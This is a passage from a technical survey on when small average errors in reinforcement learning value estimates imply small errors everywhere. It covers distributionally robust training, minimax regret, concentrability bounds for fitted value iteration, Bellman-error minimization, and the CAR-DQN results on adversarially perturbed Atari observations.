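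Even the regularised networks generalised better to some groups than to others. On Waterbirds, the difference between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its number of training examples and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

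Zhou and Liu's 2026 experiments also support this. On synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped, a stronger weight penalty reduced the gap between training and test performance under DRO. But they used linear classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about networks large enough to memorise their data.

This is a problem for value learning, because the bounds on the value error require a very close fit to the targets, and group DRO helped most on these tasks when the network could not fit its training data closely.

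### Outliers and wrong labels

DRO puts weight on points with high losses, and a mislabelled point often has a high loss. Zhai and colleagues studied this effect by training models with two forms of DRO, CVaR and a χ² ball, on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original data, both were less accurate than ERM, and their performance fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next.

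The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training points in five rounds, each time training with ERM and discarding the 200 points with the highest loss. On the remaining data, both forms of DRO became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and DRO much worse. The removal step probably also discarded points that were unusual but correct, so only the label flipping isolates the effect of wrong labels.

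The remedy proposed by Zhai and colleagues, DORO, ignores the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with CVaR plus trimming. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy was 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, respectively. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Zhai and colleagues chose the final models using group labels on validation data, which users may not have.

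Trimming does not fit well with a sup-norm goal, since a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a rare region where the model is wrong. If a region contains less than a fraction ε of the data, DORO can ignore it. Zhai and colleagues bound the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² bounds the mean squared loss. With α and ε both at 1%, the second term is about 30σ. It grows without limit as α shrinks, unless ε shrinks much faster.

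### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

Noise can lead DRO to a poor solution even when every label is legitimate. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two possible test distributions. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean under squared loss, and the only allowed estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

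| Estimate | Loss on the first | Loss on the second | Largest loss | Regret on the first | Regret on the second | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Given a choice between the estimates 0.3 and 0.6, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses 0.6 because its largest loss across the two distributions is smaller. But 0.25 of the loss on the second distribution is the variance of a coin flip, which no estimate can remove. The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is off by 0.2 on both distributions, while 0.6 is off by 0.5 on the first.

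Agarwal and Zhang therefore minimise the largest regret across distributions, where regret is the loss under a distribution minus the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves under it. They call this minimax regret optimisation (MRO). For a finite set of candidate distributions whose weights never exceed B, they prove that MRO's largest regret approaches the best possible at a rate of n^(−1/2). With squared loss and a convex class, the error is of order B/n plus a constant multiple of the best possible largest regret. They also show that, even under these assumptions, DRO's worst-case loss cannot in general converge faster than n^(−1/2).

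Minimizing regret also has a weakness. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, three functions have losses of 0, 0.5 and just over 0.5 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on a second. MRO picks the second function because its regret on the first distribution is slightly lower than the third's, even though the third is far better on the second distribution. DRO picks the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

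Regret is a better objective for regression when the goal is a small sup-norm error, provided that the adversary reweights only the inputs and leaves the distribution of targets at each input unchanged. If the class contains the true regression function f*, the regret under Q is then E_Q[(f − f*)²]. If the adversary could choose any distribution of inputs on the support, the worst-case regret would be the squared sup-norm distance between f and f* on that support, with no noise term. Regret is not enough if the adversary can also reweight the targets. In the ten-point example with a single input, the adversary could move all the weight to the targets of 10, where the best possible loss is zero, and the minimax answer would still be 5.

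Agarwal and Zhang point out that reinforcement learning already uses a similar correction, in methods that subtract the variance of the targets when minimising the Bellman error.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

All these results assume that the targets do not depend on the model. In fitted Q-iteration the targets depend on the model's earlier estimates, so a small worst-case loss in one round shows only that the new values are close to the targets, which may be wrong.

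The guarantee also covers only test distributions inside the ambiguity set. In value learning, the relevant distribution depends on the greedy policy, which can concentrate on state-action pairs that have little weight under every distribution in the set.

Finally, reweighting needs data from every region that matters, but the maximum in the Bellman target can fall on an action that is not in the dataset.

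## When does a small average error imply a small error everywhere?

A fitted value function may be exact except on a small set of states, where it is off by 1. If the training distribution μ gives this set a probability of 0.0001, the root-mean-square (RMS) error is 0.01, but the sup-norm error is 1. Under the distribution of a policy that visits the set with probability 0.01, 100 times as often as μ does, the RMS error is 0.1, ten times the training error.

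The factor of ten is the square root of the density ratio, which is the largest increase possible for any error function. If every state is at most C times as likely under the new distribution as under μ, each squared error counts at most C times as much, so the RMS error grows by at most √C. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses this density-ratio argument to bound the test error of ordinary regression.

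The argument is of little use for bounding the sup norm. To bound the largest error, we have to allow a test distribution that puts all its probability on the worst state. C is then the inverse of that state's training probability, which is infinite in a continuous state space. To get a better bound, we need to limit either the test distributions we consider or the shapes the error can take.

### How errors move through value iteration

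In value learning, the relevant distributions are over the states that policies reach. In 2003, Munos introduced a technique for tracking average errors through the iterations, for finite state spaces with known dynamics. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) extended it to infinite state spaces and finite samples.

The argument uses state values V. Let ε_k = TV_k − V_{k+1} be the fitting error at each state in round k, and let π_k be the greedy policy for V_k. For any policy π, let P_π be the operator that maps a function of the state to its expected value one step later under π.

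1. **Remove the maximum.** The maximum in T makes errors hard to add up. But TV_k is at least as large as one step of the optimal policy π* followed by V_k, so V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γP_{π*}(V* − V_k) + ε_k at every state. Likewise, V* is at least as large as one step of π_k followed by V*, which gives V* − V_{k+1} ≥ γP_{π_k}(V* − V_k) + ε_k. Both bounds are linear in the errors.
2. **Repeat over the rounds.** By round K, the error from round k has gone through K − k − 1 averaging steps and shrunk by a factor of γ for each.
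3. **Turn value error into policy loss.** Let π be the greedy policy for V_K, and let V^π be its true value. Its loss satisfies V* − V^π ≤ γP_π(V* − V^π) + γ(P_{π*} − P_π)(V* − V_K). Unrolling this inequality bounds the loss at a state by a discounted sum of value errors at states that come later.
4. **Change the distribution.** Draw the start state from a distribution ρ and follow any sequence of policies for m steps. Let c(m) be the largest possible ratio between the density of the resulting state and μ. An error with a small RMS under μ then has an RMS at most √c(m) times as large after m steps.

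In the sup norm, step 4 is unnecessary, because averaging cannot increase the largest absolute error, and the first three steps reproduce the classical bound of 2γε/(1 − γ)². For average errors, the c(m) enter through a single concentrability coefficient:

C = (1 − γ)² · Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m ≥ 1

The weights on the c(m) add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the c(m). At γ = 0.99, the mean number of steps under these weights is 199. C can be finite even when c(m) keeps growing, as long as discounting outpaces the growth. C is never larger than the earlier concentrability coefficient, which was the largest density ratio over all policies and times.

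### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Munos and Szepesvári also uses a measure of how well the function class F fits its own Bellman targets. This measure, the inherent Bellman error d(TF, F), is the largest distance from Tg to the nearest function in F, over all g in F. It is zero for a Bellman complete class. They measure distance in the μ-weighted p-norm, which is the pth root of the mean pth power of the absolute error. For p = 2, this is the RMS error.

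The theorem assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards, a closed and bounded state space, a bounded function class, a finite C and a simulator that can generate transitions from any state. For every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there are then a number of rounds K and finite sample sizes for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖V* − V^π‖ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · C^(1/p) · d(TF, F) + ε

where π is the greedy policy for V_K and the norm on the left is the p-norm weighted by ρ. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and for a fixed p the sample sizes are polynomial in 1/ε.

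For p = 1, the left side is the policy's expected loss when the start state comes from ρ. The theorem therefore bounds the policy's average loss, but not the value error V* − V_K at any particular state. The bound is also useful only when d(TF, F) is very small. At γ = 0.99, with p = 2 and C = 100, the factor in front of d(TF, F) is 198,000, ten times the factor in the sup-norm bound. But d(TF, F) is now an average error, which regression can control.

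An example from Munos separates the policy from the values. N states form a chain. The two end states cannot be left and give a reward of 1 at every step, and all other rewards are zero. From any state between them, the learner can try to move left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the learner stays where it is. The function class contains the straight-line functions of position along the chain, and the initial estimate is zero.

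The first targets are 1 at the ends and 0 elsewhere. For N > 4, the straight line with the smallest mean absolute error is again zero, and it misses the targets by 2/N on average. Every later round therefore gives the same result. At γ = 0.99, the true value of an end state is 100 and its estimate stays at 0, so the sup-norm value error is the largest possible. But with uniform μ and ρ, Munos shows that c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m, so C is at most about 180 for a chain of any length. The theorem with p = 1 then limits the average policy loss to about 7 out of 100 for a million states and about 0.7 for ten million.

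The average is small because nearly all the states are so far from either end that a policy starting there can lose little. Since the estimates are all equal, every policy is greedy, including one that starts next to an end and moves away from it, losing about 99 of a possible 100.

Munos and Szepesvári bound the policy's loss at every state under a stronger assumption. They require that, for every state and action, the next-state distribution has at most C_μ times the density of μ. The bound has the same form, with C_μ in place of C and the sup norm on the left-hand side.

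Even this version leaves the value error unbounded at single states. The final fitting error enters V_K without averaging (step 2), so a spike in that fit stays in the values. The greedy policy, however, depends on V_K only through the expected value of the next state (step 3). When C_μ = 10, a spike of height 1 and training mass 0.0001 changes that expectation by at most 0.001, which will rarely change the choice of action.

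This protection depends on looking one step ahead with a model or a simulator. A learner that acts directly on Q-values compares estimates at the current state, so the full error of a spike there enters the comparison. This is how the faulty estimate in the machine example led the owner to keep running a worn machine.

### How large the coefficient gets

The one-step coefficient C_μ and the averaged coefficient C can differ greatly. The table lists both for N states with uniform μ and ρ, in cases Munos works out.

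| Dynamics | C_μ | C |
|---|---|---|
| Every action leads to a uniformly random state | 1 | 1 |
| Every policy permutes the states | N | 1 |
| The chain, at γ = 0.99 | N | at most about 180 |
| Some policy sends every state to the same state | N | N |

Deterministic transitions are enough to raise C_μ to N, because the next state has probability 1, which is N times its probability under the uniform distribution. The averaged coefficient becomes that large only if many states lead to the same few states. This is common in control problems, where a good policy tends to steer towards a small set of desirable states.

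The largest density ratio can also exaggerate the problem. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) shows that the loss depends on the expected square of a density ratio rather than its largest value. In the opening example, the largest ratio is 100, but the ratio's mean square under μ is only about 2 because the ratio is close to 1 nearly everywhere. The paper also finds that errors in later rounds matter more, because discounting has had less time to shrink them. This suggests using more data and larger models in the final rounds.

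Fitting with a larger p also reduces the effect of C, since it penalises large errors more heavily. As p goes to infinity, C^(1/p) approaches 1 and the theorem becomes the classical sup-norm result, apart from the estimation error. But a larger p requires more data. In Munos and Szepesvári's analysis, the number of samples needed per round grows as ε^(−(2p+2)).

| p | C^(1/p) for C = 10,000 | Data needed to halve the estimation error |
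|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100 | 64 times |
| 4 | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 8 | 3.2 | 262,144 times |

These are upper bounds, so the amount of data actually needed may be smaller. The pattern resembles that in distributionally robust training, where a stronger adversary also required more data.

### Linear classes and the choice of training states

So far the error could have any shape. If the estimate and the target are both linear in the same features, their difference is too, so it cannot have a spike unless the features do.

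Let φ(x) be a vector of d features and let f(x) = θ · φ(x). Write Σ for the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ under μ, and assume it is invertible. The mean squared value of f under μ is θᵀΣθ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

f(x)² ≤ h(x) · θᵀΣθ, where h(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x)

The leverage of x, written h(x), measures how large a function can be at x while staying small on average over the training distribution. The largest ratio of the sup norm to the RMS is the square root of the largest leverage. The average leverage under μ is d, so the largest leverage is at least d.

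Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies where to take measurements. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that if the set of feature vectors is closed and bounded, some training distribution brings the maximum leverage down to d. It is the distribution that maximises the determinant of Σ. Shifting a little weight to a point x changes the logarithm of the determinant at a rate of h(x) − d, and at the maximum no such shift can help, so h(x) ≤ d everywhere. For this distribution, therefore,

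sup norm of f ≤ √d · RMS of f

The choice of training inputs has a large effect for straight lines on the interval from −1 to 1. These functions have two features, a constant and x.

| Training inputs | Largest ratio of sup norm to RMS |
|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1.41 |
| Uniform over the interval | 2 |
| Uniform from −0.1 to 0.1 | 17.3 |

In the last row, 90% of the interval has no data and the density ratio is infinite, but the ratio of the two errors is still finite because two parameters determine the whole line. For a linear class, the data need to cover every direction in feature space, which is a weaker requirement than covering every state.

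The optimal design also explains the two-state example in which fitted values diverge. The class there consists of multiples of (1, 2), so d = 1, and the optimal design puts all its weight on state 2. This is the only distribution for which the values converged at every γ. With more features, least squares under the optimal design can increase the sup norm by a factor of up to √d. A Bellman step followed by the fit is therefore guaranteed to contract only if γ√d < 1, which at γ = 0.99 requires d = 1.

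The weights of an optimal design depend only on the features, so the learner can compute them before training and keep them fixed, whereas DRO's weights depend on the losses and change as the model does. But to use the design, the learner must be able to sample the chosen states or already have data on them.

### The cost of a target outside the class

If the target lies outside the class, the √d factor also applies to the approximation error. Suppose some function f̄ in the class is within ε of the target at every state. With unlimited data, least squares returns the projection of the target onto the class. Projection leaves f̄ unchanged and does not increase RMS distances, so the fit is within ε of f̄ in RMS. Under the optimal design, it is then within √d · ε of f̄ at every state, and its error against the target is at most (1 + √d)ε. With 100 features, this bound is 11ε.

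In general, no algorithm can noticeably reduce this √d factor without exponentially many samples. Du and colleagues published lower bounds of this kind for linear function approximation in 2020, as did Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz. As Amortila and colleagues state the second result, finding a policy whose loss is at most d^(1/2−ζ) · ε takes at least exp(d^(2ζ)) samples, for any ζ > 0.

We can see why in a bandit where one arm has reward Δ and all the others have reward 0. Each arm has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two vectors is at most c in absolute value.

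- **The class is nearly right.** If θ is Δ times the good arm's vector, the linear prediction is exact for the good arm and off by at most cΔ for the others. The misspecification ε is therefore at most cΔ.
- **There is room for many arms.** Randomly chosen vectors in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a standard probability bound shows that nearly exp(dc²/4) of them can satisfy the condition.
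- **The arms give no hints.** Every arm except the good one pays the same, so the learner has to try a large share of them to find it. Until then it loses Δ, which is at least ε/c.

With d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, about 72 billion arms fit, and a learner that cannot try a large share of them loses at least 10ε. Choosing c = d^(ζ−1/2) gives the general trade-off, apart from a constant in the exponent.

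The bound applies only to learners that need far fewer samples than there are states and actions. A learner with enough data to estimate every arm separately, as in a table, avoids the factor but has no reason to use function approximation.

### Smooth functions and neural networks

Smoothness rules out narrow spikes as well. Let the states fill a D-dimensional unit cube, with training data spread uniformly, and let the error change by at most L for each unit of distance, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. An error of height M at one state cannot vanish immediately. It has to decline gradually over a distance of at least M/L, and this contributes to the average. Integrating the narrowest permitted peak, which sits in a corner of the cube, gives (for M ≤ L)

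M^(D+2) ≤ L^D · (D + 1)(D + 2)/2 · (mean squared error)

| Dimension D | Sup-norm limit when the RMS is 0.01 and L = 1 | RMS that guarantees a sup norm of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.000069 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.00000012 |

A small average error is a reasonable guarantee of a small error everywhere in one or two dimensions, but it guarantees almost nothing in ten, because a peak in the error can have a gentle slope and still occupy a tiny share of the volume.

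Munos and Szepesvári give conditions under which Bellman targets are smooth. Suppose that, per unit of distance between states, the reward changes by at most L_r and the next-state distribution changes by at most L_P in total variation, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If V is bounded by V_max, then the Bellman target TV changes by at most L_r + γV_max · L_P per unit of distance, even if V is not smooth. The class of all functions that satisfy this limit and are bounded by V_max is therefore Bellman complete.

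Together with the peak argument, this guarantees the strongest kind of convergence without worst-case training. If we fit this class by ordinary least squares to uniformly spread data, using more samples as the rounds go on, the average fitting error goes to zero. Because of smoothness, the sup-norm fitting error does too. Since T is a contraction, the values then converge to V* at every state.

However, the average error must be far smaller in higher dimensions. If γ = 0.99 and L_r, L_P and the largest reward are all 1, targets change by about 100 per unit of distance. In one dimension, an RMS fitting error of 0.00004 per round is then enough to keep the value error below 1 in the long run. In ten dimensions, the same argument requires an RMS error of about 4 · 10⁻²⁵. The condition on L_P also excludes most deterministic systems, because two different certain outcomes have the maximum total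 variation distance, however close the outcomes are to each other.

Neural networks are attractive in high dimensions because they do not need data near every point, but even a single unit can produce a spike. For example, if u is a unit vector in 100 dimensions, one standard network unit with modest weights can compute max(u · x − 0.5, 0). On the unit sphere, this function has a maximum of 0.5 but is zero outside a cap covering less than 0.0004% of the surface. Its RMS is below 0.001, and a random sample of 100,000 points will probably miss the cap completely.

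Amortila and colleagues note that sup-norm convergence is impossible in the general setting of statistical learning, a result they credit to Dong and Ma. The positive results concern particular classes. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov derived local convergence rates for least squares, which describe its accuracy at each point, not only on average. Dong and Ma proved that a polynomial number of samples is enough for sup-norm recovery of functions drawn from a Gaussian random field, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Their guarantee covers typical draws rather than every function in a class. An optimal value function is determined by the rewards, the dynamics and a maximum over actions, so it is not such a draw, and the maximum can create sharp ridges where the best action changes.

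## Does minimising the worst Bellman error bring the values close to the optimum everywhere?

Fitted Q-iteration fits each new estimate to a target computed from the previous one. Another approach minimises the Bellman error Q − TQ directly, looking for a single function that matches its own target. If that error is small at every state-action pair, a proof of a few lines shows that the value error is small too. Making the Bellman error small everywhere using data is much harder.

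### The bound and its proof

Let b be the largest absolute Bellman error of Q, and let e be its largest absolute value error. Since TQ* = Q*, we can write

Q − Q* = (Q − TQ) + (TQ − TQ*)

At every pair, Q − TQ is at most b in absolute value, and TQ − TQ* is at most γe because T is a γ-contraction. Therefore e ≤ b + γe, which gives

e ≤ b/(1 − γ)

The earlier example of an estimate that is 1 too high everywhere attains this bound exactly.

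A similar argument bounds the loss from following the greedy policy π. Let T_π be the operator that uses π's action in the next state instead of the maximum. Since π is greedy for Q, T_πQ equals TQ. T_π is also a γ-contraction, and its fixed point is π's own Q-function, so Q is within b/(1 − γ) of that function as well as of Q*. In any state, the optimal value is therefore at most b/(1 − γ) above Q's highest estimate, and the true value of π is at most b/(1 − γ) below it, so π loses at most 2b/(1 − γ) relative to the optimal policy.

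With γ = 0.99 and a worst Bellman error of b = 0.01, the value error is at most 1 and the policy loss at most 2. If we knew only that the value error was at most B = 1, the general conversion 2B/(1 − γ) would allow a loss of 200. The Bellman error gives a much tighter bound because it also limits the gap between the estimates and the greedy policy's true values.

The bound of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, one with a reward of 0.02 and the other with no reward. If both have an estimated value of 1, their targets are 1.01 and 0.99, so each has a Bellman error of 0.01. The estimates are tied, so a greedy policy may choose the action with no reward, losing 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.

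None of this requires Bellman completeness. If the class contains a function within ε of Q* everywhere, the Bellman error of that function is at most (1 + γ)ε. The function in the class with the smallest sup-norm Bellman error can do no worse, so its value error is at most

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · ε

At γ = 0.99 this bound is 199ε. It goes to zero as the class approaches Q*, which is the strongest kind of guarantee we are looking for. But it assumes we can compute TQ at every state-action pair and find the function in the class that minimises the worst Bellman error. This search can be hard because the maximum in T makes the objective non-convex even for a linear class.

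Minimising the worst Bellman error solves the two-state example in which fitted Q-iteration diverges. The estimates are (w, 2w) and the targets are (2γw, 2γw), so at γ = 0.99 the absolute Bellman errors are 0.98|w| and 0.02|w|. Both are smallest at w = 0, the correct answer. Minimising the mean squared Bellman error would also give w = 0, whatever the weights on the two states. The method succeeds here because it accounts for how changing w changes the targets, not because it uses the worst case. Baird proposed training on the squared Bellman error for this reason in the 1995 paper that contains his counterexample.

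### Why an average is not enough

The worst case matters when some Bellman error remains. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine which norms of the Bellman error bound which norms of the value error. The L^p norm integrates the pth power of the absolute error over the states, sums over the actions and takes the pth root. Setting p = ∞ gives the sup norm, which measures the worst-case error. They call the Bellman equation (L^q, L^p)-stable if there is a constant C such that, whenever the L^q Bellman error is small enough, the L^p value error is less than C times the L^q Bellman error.

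They prove that stability can fail whenever q is smaller than p. In their counterexample, the state is a position between −1 and 1, the two actions move it left or right by 0.1, and the reward is proportional to the position. They start from Q* and raise the value of moving right by h on an interval of width w just to the right of zero. The Bellman error is then zero except on that interval and on the two intervals from which an action leads into it. The table shows the results for h = 1 as w shrinks.

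| Width w of the bump | L¹ Bellman error, at most | L² value error, at least | Sup-norm value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0007 | 1 |

No constant C works for all widths, because the L² value error shrinks more slowly than the L¹ Bellman error, and the sup-norm value error does not shrink at all.

When q is at least p, Li and colleagues prove stability under further conditions. The state space must be closed and bounded, and the number of actions finite. Let m be the volume of the state space times the number of actions, and let C_p be the largest L^(p/(p−1)) norm of the next state's probability density over all state-action pairs. If γ · C_p · m^(1/p) is below 1, then

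‖Q − Q*‖_p ≤ m^(1/p − 1/q) / (1 − γ · C_p · m^(1/p)) · ‖Q − TQ‖_q

For p = q = ∞, both C_p and the powers of m equal 1, so this reduces to the factor 1/(1 − γ) derived above. For finite p the condition is hard to meet. If the state space has volume 1, there are two actions, and the next state is uniformly random, then C_p = 1 and p must be at least 69 at γ = 0.99. With four actions and densities of up to 10, the condition is guaranteed only for p above 367. The theorem therefore does not cover the root-mean-square error (p = 2) at this discount factor, although concentrability arguments can still bound a policy's average loss.

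The condition that the next state has a density also matters in the sup-norm case, because Li and colleagues define the L^∞ norm to exclude sets of states with zero volume. Suppose that every state leads to state 0 and all rewards are zero. An estimate of 1 at state 0 and γ everywhere else has a Bellman error of zero at every state except state 0. The true values are all zero, so the estimate is wrong everywhere, but its L^∞ Bellman error is zero because a single state has zero volume. The elementary proof avoids this problem by taking the maximum over every state, including state 0.

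### Weighting the error by how often states occur

DQN does not minimise an average over all states equally. Its loss averages the absolute or squared error over the pairs that its own behaviour visits. Li and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that multiplies the Bellman error at each pair by its visitation density d(s,a) before taking the maximum. If d is at least c > 0 everywhere, dividing by c recovers a bound on the unweighted error:

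e ≤ (largest value of d · |Q − TQ|) / (c · (1 − γ))

With a million pairs, c is at most one millionth. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a value error below 1 then requires a weighted Bellman error below 0.00000001.

In the machine example, the weighting also puts the largest error on a row whose estimate is correct. The faulty estimate of 5 is on a row with 1% of the data. The target for that row is 1 + ½ · 5 = 3.5, so its Bellman error is 1.5. The faulty estimate also raises the target for running a good machine by 0.5, which creates a Bellman error of 0.5 on a row that has a correct estimate and 33% of the data. After weighting, the error is 0.015 on the faulty row and 0.165 on the correct one. DRO instead lets an adversary give rare data more weight.

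The guarantee fails if the density is zero somewhere. Li and colleagues prove this for a continuous state space in which the learner visits only a discrete set of states. They construct a function that equals Q* on the visited states and their immediate successors, and Q* plus any constant h elsewhere. This function has zero weighted Bellman error but a value error of h.

They argue that random exploration satisfies the condition in practice because it gives every state-action pair a positive probability. It does give every action a positive probability in the states the learner visits, but it cannot reach every state. A deterministic system with a fixed starting state and finitely many actions can reach only a countable set of states, however randomly the learner acts, so the negative result applies to it.

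### CAR-DQN and attacked observations

Li and colleagues study the sup norm because they want policies that resist small changes to their observations. In one of their examples, a value estimate is badly wrong on many narrow, evenly spaced intervals. The intervals occupy so little of the state space that the greedy policy is nearly always right. But every state is close to one of them, so an attacker can always shift the observation into an interval where the policy chooses badly. If the sup-norm value error is small, the attacker can succeed only near the point where the optimal action changes.

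They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, assuming that a permitted perturbation never changes the optimal action. A later version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds this assumption into the definition of the decision problem and extends the method to policy-gradient learning and simulated robot control.

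Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, modifies the DQN loss in three steps:

1. **Compute the targets.** For each transition in a batch, it computes r + γ max Q(s′,a′) with a slowly updated copy of the network, as DQN does.
2. **Perturb the observation.** It searches for the small change to the observation that makes the prediction differ most from the target. Call that difference fᵢ for transition i.
3. **Reweight the batch.** It gives transition i a weight proportional to exp(fᵢ/λ).

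These softmax weights solve a small DRO problem. They maximise the weighted error minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. Suppose one transition in a batch of 32 has an error of 3 and the others have zero error. That transition gets 39% of the weight at λ = 1 and about 4% at λ = 10, where an equal share would be about 3%. Its weight approaches 100% as λ approaches zero.

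Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on four Atari games, where each observation is a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image in the most damaging direction and trims the change to the permitted size. SA-DQN is an earlier method that penalises the network when a perturbation changes its choice of action. Both robust methods also use PGD during training. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, without and with the attack.

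| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 |

CAR-DQN's advantage over other methods was smaller when training used computed bounds on the network's output instead of PGD. On RoadRunner, it then scored 49,456 under attack, compared with 45,990 for RADIAL-DQN, another robust method. When the attack was three times as strong as the one in training, RADIAL-DQN scored higher, with 42,162 to CAR-DQN's 28,588.

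The results also allow us to separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the batch weights. On RoadRunner, four versions of the loss gave these scores:

| Loss | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, no perturbations | 43,795 | 0 |
| Perturbations, equal weights | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Perturbations, softmax weights with λ = 1 | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Perturbations, only the largest error in the batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

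Most of the resistance to attack came from perturbing the observations, which does not reweight the data. The softmax weights added to this resistance and also raised the score without an attack. Training only on the largest error in each batch, the closest approximation to the sup norm, roughly halved the scores with and without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor use of the other samples. But on the three simpler games, training only on the largest error did nearly as well as using softmax weights.

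These experiments measured game scores under perturbed observations. They did not compare the learned values with Q*, which nobody knows for these games, so they provide no direct evidence that the values are accurate everywhere. A policy can also resist an attack when its values are inaccurate, as long as its ranking of the actions is stable.

CAR-DQN also does not minimise the quantity in the theorem, because it takes the maximum over a batch of visited transitions and treats the targets as fixed during each gradient step. It is closer to worst-case regression repeated over many rounds than to a search for the function with the smallest Bellman error.

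### Why sampled errors mislead

If the algorithm did differentiate through the targets, it would have a problem with noise. For a single transition, Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the temporal-difference (TD) error, Q(s,a) minus the sampled target, from the Bellman error, which is its average over possible rewards and next states. Squaring the TD error gives

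E[(TD error)²] = (Q − TQ)² + Var(r + γ max Q(s′,a′))

for each pair (s,a). The variance depends on Q, so a learner can lower the loss by making the next states look more alike, even when their values differ.

For example, suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and both end the run. At γ = 0.99, the true values of A, B and C are 0.495, 1 and 0. We fit a table with one cell per state to an unlimited number of runs by minimising the squared TD error.

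| Values | A | B | C | Squared TD error per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.495 | 1 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Minimising the loss | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.124 |

Even with a table and unlimited data, the estimated values of B and C are off by about 0.25. Minimising the largest sampled error instead of the average gives almost the same values, so worst-case training does not correct the bias.

An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error requires two independent next states from the same state-action pair, which is known as the double-sampling problem. The product of the two TD errors has expected value (Q − TQ)² because their noise is independent. A simulator can supply the second sample, but a dataset from a continuous state space rarely contains the same pair twice. Deterministic systems avoid the problem because the TD error at a given pair has zero variance.

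Fitted Q-iteration avoids this bias by computing its targets from the previous estimate, so their variance does not depend on the function it is fitting. However, its training loss is then no longer directly linked to the bound b/(1 − γ).

### Letting an adversary choose the weights

Squaring creates the bias, so another remedy is to keep the TD error linear. Let f be any weight function of the state and action, positive or negative. Then

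E_μ[f · (TD error)] = E_μ[f · (Q − TQ)]

because the noise averages out at each pair. The learner looks for a Q that keeps this average close to zero for every f in some class, while an adversary looks for the f that makes it largest. *Minimax* objectives of this kind appear in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), where the adversary maximises the square of the weighted average. The square is outside the expectation, so one next state per transition is enough.

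The weight class determines what the objective measures. For example, the faulty machine estimate has absolute Bellman errors of 0.5 on a row with 33% of the data, 1.5 on the row with 1%, and zero elsewhere.

| Limit on the weights f | What the adversary obtains | Faulty machine estimate |
|---|---|---|
| \|f\| at most 1 everywhere | Mean absolute Bellman error | 0.18 |
| Mean of f² at most 1 | Root-mean-square Bellman error | 0.32 |
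| Mean of \|f\| at most 1, and \|f\| at most 10 | CVaR of the absolute Bellman error at α = 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean of \|f\| at most 1 | Largest absolute Bellman error where μ is positive | 1.5 |

With the richest class (last row), the adversary can put a weight of 100 on the rare row and zero on the others, so the objective becomes the sup norm. Given unlimited data, the learner can therefore minimise the largest Bellman error on the support of μ without knowing the transition probabilities.

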